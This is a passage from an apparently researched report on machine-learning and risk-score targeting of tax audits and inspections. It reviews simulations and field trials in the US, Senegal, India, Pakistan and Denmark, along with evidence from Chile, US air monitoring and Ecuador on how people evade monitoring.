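In the Italian study, the gain in detected evasion also depended heavily on what the model was trained to predict. An ordinary linear regression explained less than half as much of the variation in evasion as the random forest, yet it still raised detected evasion by 31%. A random forest trained to predict recovered tax instead raised detected evasion by only 8%. Models trained on the two targets select different people because large evaders often do not pay what an audit finds they owe.

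### Why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often

Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

The IRS does not record race, so researchers had to estimate it. They used Bayes' rule to calculate each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. If a hypothetical taxpayer's surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, their first name is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in their neighborhood, the odds rise 24-fold, to a probability of about 77%. This calculation assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true.

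The researchers then estimated the audit rates in two ways. One method counts a person with a 77% estimated probability of being Black as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups and so understates the gap. The other method fits a straight line to the relationship between audits and the estimated probability, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap, because names and neighborhoods can also be a sign of low income, which makes an audit more likely regardless of race. The researchers checked both errors on about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, whom they matched to voter records that list each person's race. The errors went in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

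About 70% of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Among unmarried men with dependents, the difference was more than four percentage points. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

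Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely explanation, because software chooses most of these audits and race is not one of its inputs. Larger tax errors do not explain the gap either. Elzayn and colleagues found that among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

### Credits or total tax

The best-supported explanation is what the audits target. The program behind about three-quarters of them looks for people who wrongly claim refundable credits, which the government pays out even if they exceed the tax owed. Claimants can underreport tax in other ways, such as by hiding business income.

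To see what difference this makes, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits of claimants, for whom they knew the true errors. They ranked these returns in four ways and each time "audited" the same share as the IRS does, 1.45%. Two of the rankings use predictions from a model. The other two use the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, and so show what a perfect model would do:

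| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All underreported tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The model that predicts overclaimed credits produces audit rates close to the IRS's actual ones, while the model that predicts all underreported tax reverses the gap in audit rates. Audits selected by the second model also find slightly more unpaid tax on average than audits selected by a perfect model of overclaimed credits would. An agency that cares about total tax would therefore gain more from switching to predicting all underreported tax than from perfecting its predictions of overclaimed credits.

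An auditor who checked only the models' precision, meaning the share of selected returns that had some underreporting, would have rated the two about equally and missed the problem. That share was about 89% for the credit model and 90% for the total-tax model.

The racial gap reverses because the two targets pick out different mistakes. Someone who wrongly claims a child can lose thousands of dollars in credits. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of Black claimants made an error about dependents, compared with at most 16% of others. They suspect marriage rates play a part, because an adult who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child. But credits are capped and hidden income is not, so the largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. Those people are disproportionately not Black.

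The model's accuracy also affects the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. The gap would be about 1.1 percentage points with a perfect model of overclaimed credits, but it was about 1.8 with the real predictions. One reason may be that the IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the father's name is missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

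The IRS has practical reasons to audit people who claim credits. Auditing a claimant without substantial business income costs about $23, usually by letter, while auditing one with substantial business income costs about $370. Under the total-tax target, the share of these costlier audits would rise from 3% to 93%, raising the average cost from roughly $33 to $345. By the models' estimates, each audit would also find about $4,200 more, which far exceeds the added cost. But an agency with a fixed number of examiners would have to audit far fewer claimants, at least at first. About two-thirds of audits of claimants also take place before the IRS pays the refund, so it does not have to recover the money later. Elzayn and colleagues did not include that advantage in their comparison.

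Cheap audits by letter also produce less reliable ground truth. If a taxpayer does not reply, the IRS generally rejects the claim, although the person may have qualified for the credit and not understood the letter. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. A model trained on these results would treat a missing reply as proof of a violation and might direct more audits at people who struggle to reply.

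Changing the target would leave audits racially unequal, because non-Black claimants would then be audited at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. Whether that is fairer depends on whether audit rates should reflect the amount of tax at stake, the number of mistakes or something else, a question that improving the model cannot settle.

### Revenue after the audit

Both targets count only what an audit finds in the return under review, but an audit can also change what people report in later years. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each dollar the IRS spends on audits initially raises $2.17 on average, and $6.30 for the richest 0.1% of taxpayers. Audits of rich people cost more, but the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost.

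In the years after an audit, taxpayers pay at least three times as much extra tax as the audit itself raised. Boning and colleagues measured this with random audits, because people the IRS selects on suspicion might have reported differently in later years even without an audit. With the later revenue included, an additional dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median income. A model trained only on the immediate result of each audit therefore ignores at least three-quarters of the revenue.

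An audit's effect on later revenue seems to depend on the kind of audit, so it may not rise in proportion to the immediate result. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that audits in person generally made people more compliant afterwards, while audits by mail sometimes made them less so. In 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants by mail. If the finding holds for these claimants, some of the audits may reduce revenue in later years and so cost the government more than the $23 spent on each.

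In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) included an audit's effect on later tax payments in their rule for choosing whom to audit. They had data on all income tax returns in Pakistan, where the authorities chose audits entirely at random in some years. IGC's *Tax evasion across the income distribution*, a page on a related research project, dates the switch to random selection to between 2013 and 2015. Lacoste and Farooq used the random years to estimate, for each taxpayer, the tax an audit would recover at once, the long-run change in tax paid and the cost of the audit. They then applied the resulting rule to years in which officials had chosen at least some of the audits.

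The actual audits lost about 173,000 rupees each (about $1,700), while the best rule was expected to gain 285,000 rupees (about $2,800). Ranking taxpayers by their expected long-run response worked better than ranking them by immediate recovery. As in Italy, the gain is calculated from past data, and the government has not collected it.

Other research from Pakistan gives reason for caution. Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) studied random audits of firms that pay value-added tax. Almost a third of the firms evaded tax, but the audits had no detectable effect on the firms' later behavior. Best's *A Bird in the Hand* reports that the government recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax that random audits detected. The conflict with the earlier research may be due to the different taxes studied. Alternatively, audits may make some taxpayers more compliant and others less so. The average effect could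 then be zero, and a model could still do well by choosing the right people to audit. But the model would have to estimate how the effect differs between individuals, which is much harder than estimating an average.

### The IRS's newer models

IRS use of AI has grown quickly since August 2022, when the agency listed only 10 applications, according to GAO. Several newer selection models avoid selective labels by not using audit results at all. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), describes how they work. The software learns how the lines on current returns usually relate to each other and calculates an expected amount for each line. The further the reported amount is from the expected one, the higher the risk score. In an invented example, if firms of a certain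 size and turnover usually deduct about $200,000 for travel, a firm that deducts $900,000 will get a high score for that line.

These models are a form of anomaly detection and share its main weakness, since an unusual deduction may be legal. Audit results can show which anomalies are violations, but TIGTA found that the IRS did not routinely use those results to improve the models. The IRS also had no adequate process for checking whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced. It could not supply specific results for one model it had used since 2021 to choose corporate returns for audit.

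The evidence from before the models went into use is mixed. One model suggests three issues for an examiner to check on an individual's return. It replaced employees who often disagreed about the same returns, and it freed 14 of them to carry out audits. Another model would choose which individual returns to audit. A pilot suggested it would bring in more tax per hour of work but also lead to more audits that ended with no change to the return. That would be a success if the agency's goal were revenue, but not if it were to leave honest taxpayers alone. The IRS had not decided whether to use this model.

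TIGTA recommended using audit results to monitor and refine the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing. This would help the agency drop suggestions that never turn up violations. But retraining the models only on audits they selected would bring back the problem of selective labels, so the IRS also needs results from returns with low scores. For its partnership model, it has begun to review a sample of returns that the model rated as free of risk, which is an inexpensive way to look for missed violations.

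The partnership model has the clearest results so far, and they are poor. Partnerships pass their profits on to their partners, sometimes through many layers of other partnerships, and are hard to audit. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy for Examining Large* (2026) reports that the model analyzed 282,884 returns for 2021 and identified 1,617 of the largest partnerships. Staff reviewed 150 of these and chose 82 returns to audit. By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of the audits, 33 of them (92%) with no change.

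The final no-change rate will probably be lower, because audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner. If all 46 remaining cases led to a change, the rate would fall to 40%. Audits of large partnerships also had a bad record before the model existed. According to Accounting Today's *IRS plans better audits of large partnerships*, more than 80% of those for 2010 to 2018 ended with no change, and those that did change a return lowered the reported amount by $264,000 on average. The 36 finished cases are too few to tell whether the model does any worse.

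A "no change" result is also weak ground truth here, because it may mean either that the partnership complied or that the examiners could not trace the money through its layers of ownership. A better model would select fewer compliant partnerships, but tracing the money requires more skilled examiners. The IRS unit responsible lost more than a fifth of its staff during 2025.

The IRS ran the model only once, so it left out 2,204 returns filed after February 2023. TIGTA warns that this gives large partnerships a way to avoid a layer of review. For example, a partnership whose tax year ends in June can get an extension until the following March, after the model has run. The IRS has agreed to run the model several times a year.

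A much simpler check, for discrepancies in balance sheets, produced more leads than the IRS could handle. In October 2023 the agency wrote to 483 partnerships with such a discrepancy. It received no reply from 163 of them and rejected the explanations of another 182. In April 2024 it decided not to audit any of the 483, partly because it needed the staff for the partnerships that the AI model had helped select.

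## Field trials: inspections chosen by models and by officials

Selecting a good case achieves nothing if officials never audit it. Simulations based on past audits cannot capture this problem, because they include only cases that officials audited. In a field trial, officials receive real cases that a model or formula has selected, and researchers track what happens to each case.

Few field trials have compared inspections chosen by models with those chosen by officials. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have long recommended that tax agencies use risk scores to choose audits. Yet Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, knew of no earlier study that measured what happens when a government adopts risk scoring.

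### Senegal: a risk score against the inspectors

Until 2018 Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as leaving out firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formula. This freedom lets an experienced inspector use what he knows about a firm, but also spare a friend or pick a firm that will pay a bribe.

From 2018 the tax administration let a risk score choose about half of the audits in the offices that took part. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the trial's public registration, set out the procedure for the first year. Inspectors proposed their cases without knowing the score's choices. The researchers then took the same number of firms in each office from the top of the score's ranking. Their plan contained these audits:

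| Type of audit | Inspectors' choice only | Score's choice only | Chosen by both | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 150 | 151 | 16 | 0 |
| Short | 278 | 285 | 33 | 202 |

In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can request information for up to a year. In a short audit, one inspector checks the firm's tax returns from the office, often without the firm knowing. For the short audits, a computer randomly divided the cases selected by score and those selected at random among the inspectors in each office.

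The score added up two kinds of warning signs. Discrepancies were differences between a firm's own returns and what others reported about it, such as customs records that implied higher sales than the firm declared. Anomalies were unusual values, such as an unusually low profit for a firm of that size and sector. The researchers used a fixed formula rather than a trained model because they wanted inspectors to be able to understand it, and because Senegal had few records of past audits for a model to learn from.

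Audits selected by inspectors did better than those selected by score. The current abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the score-selected audits, which detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Corruption did not fall, perhaps because the score was used only to select firms, and inspectors still decided what to report about them.

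These figures have changed several times:

| Version | Audits chosen by the score | Evasion they detected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4 points less likely to start | About the same |
| April 2024 | Less likely to take place | A similar amount |
| September 2025 | 18 points less likely to take place | 89% less |
| Current | 17 points less likely to take place | 47% less |

The last row appears to be the correct one to cite. A listing of the World Bank paper updated in May 2026 gives 17 points and 47%. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), the official record of the paper's data and code, gives the same figures. A listing of the paper at the Centre for Economic Policy Research still gave 18 points and 89% in October 2026. The revision is large, and none of these records gives a reason for it. For every $100 of evasion uncovered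 in cases chosen by inspectors, cases chosen by the score uncovered $53 according to the current figure and $11 according to the earlier one.

Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced all the main results. Their review is also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. The reproduction rules out a mismatch between the code and the published tables, but it does not establish that the paper measures evasion in the best way. One result probably depends a good deal on how evasion is measured, since it changed from "similar" to 89% and then to 47%. The finding that inspectors neglected the cases selected by the score is more reliable, because it appears in every version.

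### Better choices or more effort?

Bachas and colleagues think the results reflect the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Early results from 2022 support the last explanation. Information from customs, government payments or trading partners was available for only about 28% of taxpayers. Audits chosen by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors when the firm had such information, and less likely when it didn't.

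Firm size may matter just as much. In the 2022 results, the firms that inspectors chose had 50 to 80% more revenue than those the score selected, and both groups evaded a similar share. If that still holds, a typical firm on the score's list would hide 33 to 44% less money because it is smaller, which would account for most of the 47%. The score compared firms with others of similar size, so it did not favor large ones. An agency that wants revenue could adjust the score to favor larger firms without getting any better at recognizing evasion.

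Inspectors may also have worked harder on the cases they chose themselves. The administration told them to treat all cases equally, but it could not legally change their pay to encourage this. If inspectors carried out, say, 80% of the audits they chose and 63% of those the score chose, that difference alone would reduce the evasion detected among the score's cases by about a fifth. In an abstract from April 2024, Brockmeyer reported that observable differences between the firms could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the score's audits. Inspectors may have been reluctant to do them, or they may have known something about these firms that was not in the data. A future trial could separate judgment from effort by giving each inspector an unlabeled list that mixes the score's choices with those of colleagues.

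For a random selection of short audits, inspectors received the score's main warning signs, sometimes with a spreadsheet of the firm's data. In the 2022 results, the extra information made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase what they found.

The researchers later used a random forest, the method from the Italian simulation, to estimate whether a trained model would have done better than the inspectors. They concluded that it would have raised detected evasion only "moderately". This estimate does not account for inspectors ignoring the model's choices.

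### India: an accurate model that changed little

A trial in India tested a model trained to find "bogus" firms, which exist only on paper and sell fake invoices to real businesses. Under a value-added tax, a business pays tax on its sales but deducts the tax already paid on its purchases. A shop that owes 10,000 rupees in tax on its sales can therefore buy an invoice showing 8,000 rupees of tax on purchases it never made, and pay only 2,000. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites media estimates that such firms cost Delhi around $300 million a year.

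The three researchers had earlier built a model to identify bogus firms in Delhi, which they described in *Who's bogus?* (2018). Selective labels were already a problem, because a firm that inspectors had not caught might still be bogus.

Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, field-tested a model of this kind. They trained it on several years of tax returns from an Indian state and used its predictions to send inspectors to suspicious firms. They also randomly withheld some firms from inspection. The visits confirmed that the model was good at finding firms that did not exist. But the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations the tax department canceled or the amount of tax it recovered, compared with the withheld group.

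An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model flags 200 firms and inspectors visit a random 100 of them. They find that 80 do not exist, a precision of 80%, and the department cancels 60 registrations. If the department also cancels 55 of the other 100, perhaps because those firms stopped filing returns, the visits led to only five additional cancellations. Without this comparison group, the department would credit the model with all 60.

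Barwahwala and colleagues blame selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems. Selection bias can have this effect when a model learns from firms that officials caught by their usual methods, because it then becomes good at finding similar firms, which officials might have caught anyway. IGC, a research center on economic growth, adds that such models learn from proxies that do not quite match the violations officials can legally act on. For example, an empty office suggests a firm is bogus, but the department may need more than that to cancel its registration or collect tax from its customers.

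Delays within the department can undo the benefit of even a perfect prediction. If the inspector who finds an empty office has to wait for a colleague to cancel the registration, the firm can keep issuing invoices in the meantime, and by the time the department acts there may be no one left to collect what is owed from.

The increase was not statistically significant, but it may still be real and small. The trial also compared the model's inspections with no inspections, so inspections chosen by officials might have achieved just as little. According to EDI, a research program funded by the UK government, the researchers originally planned to compare the model with the authority's current method in Delhi. An agency deciding whether to replace its method needs that comparison.

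### Dakar: valuing property instead of finding violations

In another Senegalese trial, an algorithm clearly outperformed officials at a different task, valuing buildings for property tax. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighborhoods in the capital, Dakar, with over 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one, officials judged the value of each property themselves. In the other, an algorithm calculated it from satellite images and from building features that officials recorded. The researchers also applied a second algorithm, which used no information from officials, to the same neighborhoods.

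Certified assessors independently valued 2,289 of the properties, and their valuations served as the ground truth. The first algorithm, which used officials' input, reduced the gap between official and market value by 45%, and the one without officials' input reduced it by 56%. The first algorithm was less accurate because officials entered some features of the buildings incorrectly.

Officials' own valuations were too low, especially for expensive homes. As a result, the most expensive fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, when the law implied 8.6%. The rate was 6.6% under the algorithm without officials' input.

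Officials seem to have undervalued expensive homes because they did not know what such homes were worth. Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign that bribery was the reason. When they showed officials photographs of properties, the officials undervalued the expensive ones in the same way, even though they had nothing to gain from a low estimate. Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, so Knebelmann and colleagues recommend leaving those to officials and using the algorithm for the rest.

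The same kind of assessors supplied the 4,916 valuations used to build the algorithms and the valuations used to judge them, which could favor the algorithms. The researchers tested the algorithms on properties that were not used to build them, and also rebuilt them with values from their own surveys. The rebuilt algorithms predicted less well than the originals but still did better than the officials.

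### When a formula beats an official

The audit and property trials reached opposite results under the same national tax administration. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that they could pay assessors to establish the ground truth before building their algorithm. The designers of the audit score had no comparable way to learn which firms were evading tax. The inspectors who choose audits are also highly skilled, while the officials who valued property knew little about expensive homes.

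The data may matter even more. A firm chooses what to report on its tax return, but a building's owner doesn't control how large it appears in a satellite image. This fits the early finding from the audit trial that the score did better when a firm's returns could be checked against someone else's records.

It is impossible to tell from only two trials how much each of these differences contributed. But a compliance monitor is much more like the audit score than the property algorithm, because it looks for conduct that people try to hide and someone has to act on its flags. The 56% from Dakar is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would find violations better than experienced staff do.

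### Denmark: changing the depth of an audit

Companies in Denmark withhold tax when they pay dividends, and some shareholders can claim it back. False claims are a way to commit fraud, so the Danish Tax Agency audits them, some lightly and others in depth. Bjerre-Nielsen and Christiansen (2023), in *Revenue Gains from Adopting Machine Learning*, registered a trial of whether a model trained on past audits could improve this division. It covers 1,008 claims that the agency received in 2020:

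| Agency's plan | Risk according to the model | Claims | Audit in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Roughly the highest 5% | 258 | In depth for a random half |
| In depth | Lowest 20% | 250 | Light for a random half |
| In depth | Remaining 80% | About 500 | In depth for all |

In-depth audits of high-risk claims should uncover violations that light audits would miss, while light audits of low-risk claims save work but may let some violations through. The researchers split each group at random so that they can estimate the gain and the loss separately and subtract one from the other. Because the agency had already sorted the claims, the trial also measures what the model adds to the staff's judgment, which the Indian trial could not do.

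The trial will probably give a clearer answer about the high-risk claims than about the low-risk ones. If 4% of the low-risk claims break the rules, in-depth audits of 125 of them would find about five violations. Light audits of the other 125 might find two, but a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The trial might therefore show that the model finds more fraud without establishing that it is safe to check the low-risk claims less carefully.

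The researchers expected to finish collecting data in November 2023. In April 2026 the trial registry still listed no results or papers.

### From these countries to richer ones

The Italian simulation assumes that auditors would have pursued the model's choices as thoroughly as their own, but the Senegalese trial gives reason to doubt this. The simulation also counts all the evasion in the selected audits as a gain from the selection, whereas the Indian trial subtracted what would have happened without an inspection. A model that performs well in a simulation can therefore do little to improve enforcement.

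EDI's *Audit Selection under Weak Fiscal Capacity* notes that many agencies in richer countries already select audits by risk, which takes data and skills that poorer countries often lack. Even so, inspectors in richer countries keep a lot of discretion. In Britain, staff chose 55% of cases at their own discretion, while 35% were chosen by risk score and 10% at random, according to 2011 figures cited by Bachas and colleagues. Such agencies usually need to know whether a new model improves on an older one combined with human screening, and the studies in Senegal and India didn't test this.

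A risk score would probably do better in a country where employers and banks report most income to the tax authority, since the Senegalese score did better when it had outside records. A rich agency also has more past audits to train a model on. But money alone seems less likely to make staff follow a model's advice or act promptly on what they find. The IRS had far more data than Senegal's tax administration and still lacked the staff to audit the partnerships it had flagged.

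An agency can measure this problem without a large research project. For a few months, it can skip inspections for a small random share of the taxpayers its model flags, then compare the tax it eventually collects from them with the tax it collects from the flagged taxpayers it inspected. It would lose some tax in the meantime, but it would learn how much of the tax credited to the model it would have collected anyway.

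## Evidence on evasion: where violations go when monitoring tightens

The trials in Senegal and India mostly examined what officials do with a flag. Rule-breakers also react to monitoring, but researchers can measure that reaction only with data that do not depend on the monitor's flags. The strongest studies with such data cover fish stalls, air pollution and tax returns. None tested an AI monitor, so they are evidence about how people respond to checks in general.

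### Illegal fish sales in Chile

Every September, Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and heavily overfished species, while the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a 2015 trial in which the national fisheries service let researchers randomly choose which market vendors its inspectors would visit.

The vendors travel in groups that set up in different neighborhoods on fixed days of the week. Inspectors were to visit 83 of the 106 groups. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule, such as 9 a.m. every Monday and Wednesday, and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. The researchers also varied the number of visits, so that 49 groups had one a week and 34 had two.

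To measure violations independently, 29 mystery shoppers made about 900 visits in total to try to buy hake. They did not know which markets were due for inspections, and the inspectors did not know about the study. The shoppers could find out whether a stall would sell them hake, but not how much it sold.

In some areas the fisheries service ran a consumer campaign, with letters, flyers and posters that asked residents to respect the ban. Sales fell during the month even in markets with neither inspections nor a campaign, where about 43% of vendors had sold hake at the start. The table gives the further change in the share of stalls selling hake:

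| Treatment | Fresh hake on open display | Hake in any form |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | −17.8 points | −13.0 points |
| Consumer campaign only | −13.3 points | −13.1 points |
| Both | −17.9 points | −13.9 points |

Inspections appear more effective in the first column than in the second because some vendors hid their hake or claimed to have frozen it before the ban, a claim inspectors tended to tolerate. An agency that counted only open sales would have overestimated the effect by more than a third. The second estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that inspections had no effect on all hake sales combined.

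In markets that inspectors visited, 7.2% of vendors sold hake as "frozen" and 3.2% kept the hake they sold hidden. The shoppers found neither practice in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometers away. Much of the "frozen" hake was not frozen. Many vendors admitted that it was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to say their fish was frozen. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding it or selling it as "frozen".

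Unpredictable inspections reduced all hake sales by 19.2 points and predictable ones by 6.0, and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Weekly visits reduced sales by 16.2 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7.0, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent inspections backfired, and the week-by-week pattern gives their conclusion some support, because the two groups started out alike and then diverged.

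Their explanation is that each visit makes a vendor expect more visits, which discourages sales, but also shows her what inspectors overlook. As an invented example, suppose that selling hake for a day earns $20 and that a vendor expects an inspection with a probability of 20%. If she sells openly, the expected fine is $40, so she doesn't sell. If she has learned precautions that cost $5 a day and avoid the fine in 70% of inspections, the expected fine falls to $12 and she makes an average profit of $3. Experience with inspectors can therefore lead a vendor who was complying to start violating the rules.

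In the researchers' model, frequent visits do better again in the long run, because vendors have little left to learn while the risk of a visit stays high. The ban lasts only a month, so the trial could not test this. The researchers did not specify their tests of the learning model before the trial, so those results are more tentative than the comparison of schedules. If the explanation is right, violators could learn much faster from an automated filter that responds at once to every attempt than from an inspector who comes twice a week.

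Some hake sales moved elsewhere. Vendors whom inspectors always visited at the same market on the same weekday kept selling hake at their other stops. Vendors whom inspectors visited at different markets reduced their sales by a further 9 points in the second half of the month. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the fisheries service chose which market to visit instead of selecting it at random.

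Illegal sales showed no sign of shifting to other vendors. Uninspected markets near inspected ones, or with the same suppliers, sold slightly less hake than other uninspected markets, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Some vendors appear to have switched to legal fish. Fishermen who supplied the inspected markets were also 24 percentage points more likely to report lower earnings than in the previous September, so at least part of the decline in hake sales was probably real. By contrast, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite earlier research on policing in which intensive patrols moved crime to nearby areas and left the total amount of violent crime unchanged.

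The consumer campaign reduced hake sales about as much as the average inspection program, and vendors exposed only to the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any fish. It cost $4.98 per hake saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable inspections and $4.51 for unpredictable ones. The government chose to expand the campaign, partly because vendors might find new ways around inspections in later years. Such a campaign works by reducing what a violation earns, so it suits offenses that depend on willing customers. It would do little about tax evasion, which has no customers to persuade.

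### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses measurements of airborne particles to decide whether a county meets federal limits. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites sample only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. Because the sampling day moves through the week, traffic and factory hours should not follow the same cycle. The schedule is therefore almost as good as a random one for testing whether polluters respond to it.

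Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on days when monitoring sites took air samples with pollution on days when they did not. Around sites that sampled only on some days, particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on sampling days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit, and almost vanished when the same county's air had been good. There was no corresponding gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where a site stopped operating.

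A small gap can matter for a county near the limit. Suppose pollution is 7% lower on sampling days than on other days, and readings on the ground fall by the same percentage. A county whose air actually averages 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter would then record about 14.6, below the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time.

Yet polluters do not seem to have offset the cleaner days by polluting more on the others. Zou examined what happened after monitoring sites closed and found that the gap came from cutbacks on sampling days. If so, monitoring reduced total pollution by only about 0.3% (1.6% on one day in six) and gave the EPA a misleading picture of the other five days.

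The EPA penalizes counties rather than individual factories for exceeding these limits, and local governments may have helped coordinate the cutbacks. On sampling days, governments in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less. The largest gaps were also more common in areas with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can presumably slow down for a day more easily than other plants.

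None of this monitoring involved AI; each site draws air through a filter, which staff collect and a laboratory analyzes. But the absence of a gap at sites with daily samples is relevant to software that can check every payment or post, since a violator can't wait for a day without monitoring. Daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily sampling would add about $12 million to a $48 million annual budget.

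Constant monitoring works only while the monitor is on. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on those days. This is weaker evidence of evasion than the six-day cycle, because the conditions that cause bad air might also cause equipment to fail. Still, people who are held responsible for a monitor's results may interfere with it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention a scheme in India to penalize negligent nurses that worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and after 18 months it had no effect.

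### Higher revenue and higher costs in Ecuador

In Senegal, the risk score worked better when the tax administration had outside records on a firm. Ecuador's experience suggests that outside records on one part of a tax return may not be enough.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied Ecuador's first large-scale use of third-party records to check companies' declared revenue. The tax authority used automated data matching, with no AI model, to compare the revenue each company declared with what its customers, credit card companies, banks and the customs service had reported. In 24% of all corporate filings, the company had declared less revenue than the outside records showed. In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed nearly 8,000 companies about discrepancies in returns from earlier years and asked them to file corrected versions.

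Only 10 to 20% of the companies did so. Some emails never reached the right person, but most companies failed to respond, and legal constraints made it hard to prosecute them.

When the email gave the authority's figure, the companies that responded raised their reported revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and 36% of them matched the figure exactly. When the email mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount, they raised it by only 36 cents per dollar. In both cases they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

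For a company with a discrepancy of $100,000, this would mean $93,000 more in revenue and about $89,000 more in costs, leaving less than $4,000 more in profit. Under Ecuador's rules, a company paid 15% of its profit to its employees and 25% of the rest in tax, so it would owe about $800 more in tax. If its costs had stayed the same, it would have owed nearly $20,000 more. An agency that measured only how much revenue these companies corrected would have considered the emails a success.

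The authority did not choose the companies at random, but the timing makes the cause of the amendments fairly clear. The companies had completed all the transactions years earlier, so an amended return could change only what they reported, and they had little other reason to revise an old return. It is harder to tell how many of the added costs were false. Tax officials told the researchers that they look closely at profit margins when choosing audits. A company can therefore avoid attention by hiding some revenue along with some genuine costs, so that it looks small but reasonably profitable. In 26% of filings, the declared costs were indeed lower than outside records showed.

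Honest mistakes probably don't explain most of the changes. More than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000, and companies most often put the added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify. However many of the added costs were real, the emails did little to reduce the profit that companies were hiding. Companies could add costs in the same way if an AI model scored only their revenue.

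### Tax returns after an audit

Beer and colleagues, who found that audits by mail sometimes reduce later compliance, studied about 17,000 self-employed Americans whose 2014 returns the IRS had audited. They compared them with 360,000 people whom it had not audited, giving more weight to those who resembled the audited group on over 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score. They then compared how much each group's reported tax changed:

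| Type of audit | Start of audit | Change in reported tax |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Before the taxpayer filed the next return | +42% ($2,500) on average over two years |
| In person | After the taxpayer filed the next return | +21% ($1,600) |
| By mail | Before the taxpayer filed the next return | −3% ($71) in the first year, −6% ($127) in the second |
| By mail | After the taxpayer filed the next return | +26% ($1,294) |

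This method is less reliable than random assignment, because IRS staff may choose a return for reasons that are not in the data. But audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 gave similar results, as did weighting the comparison group differently.

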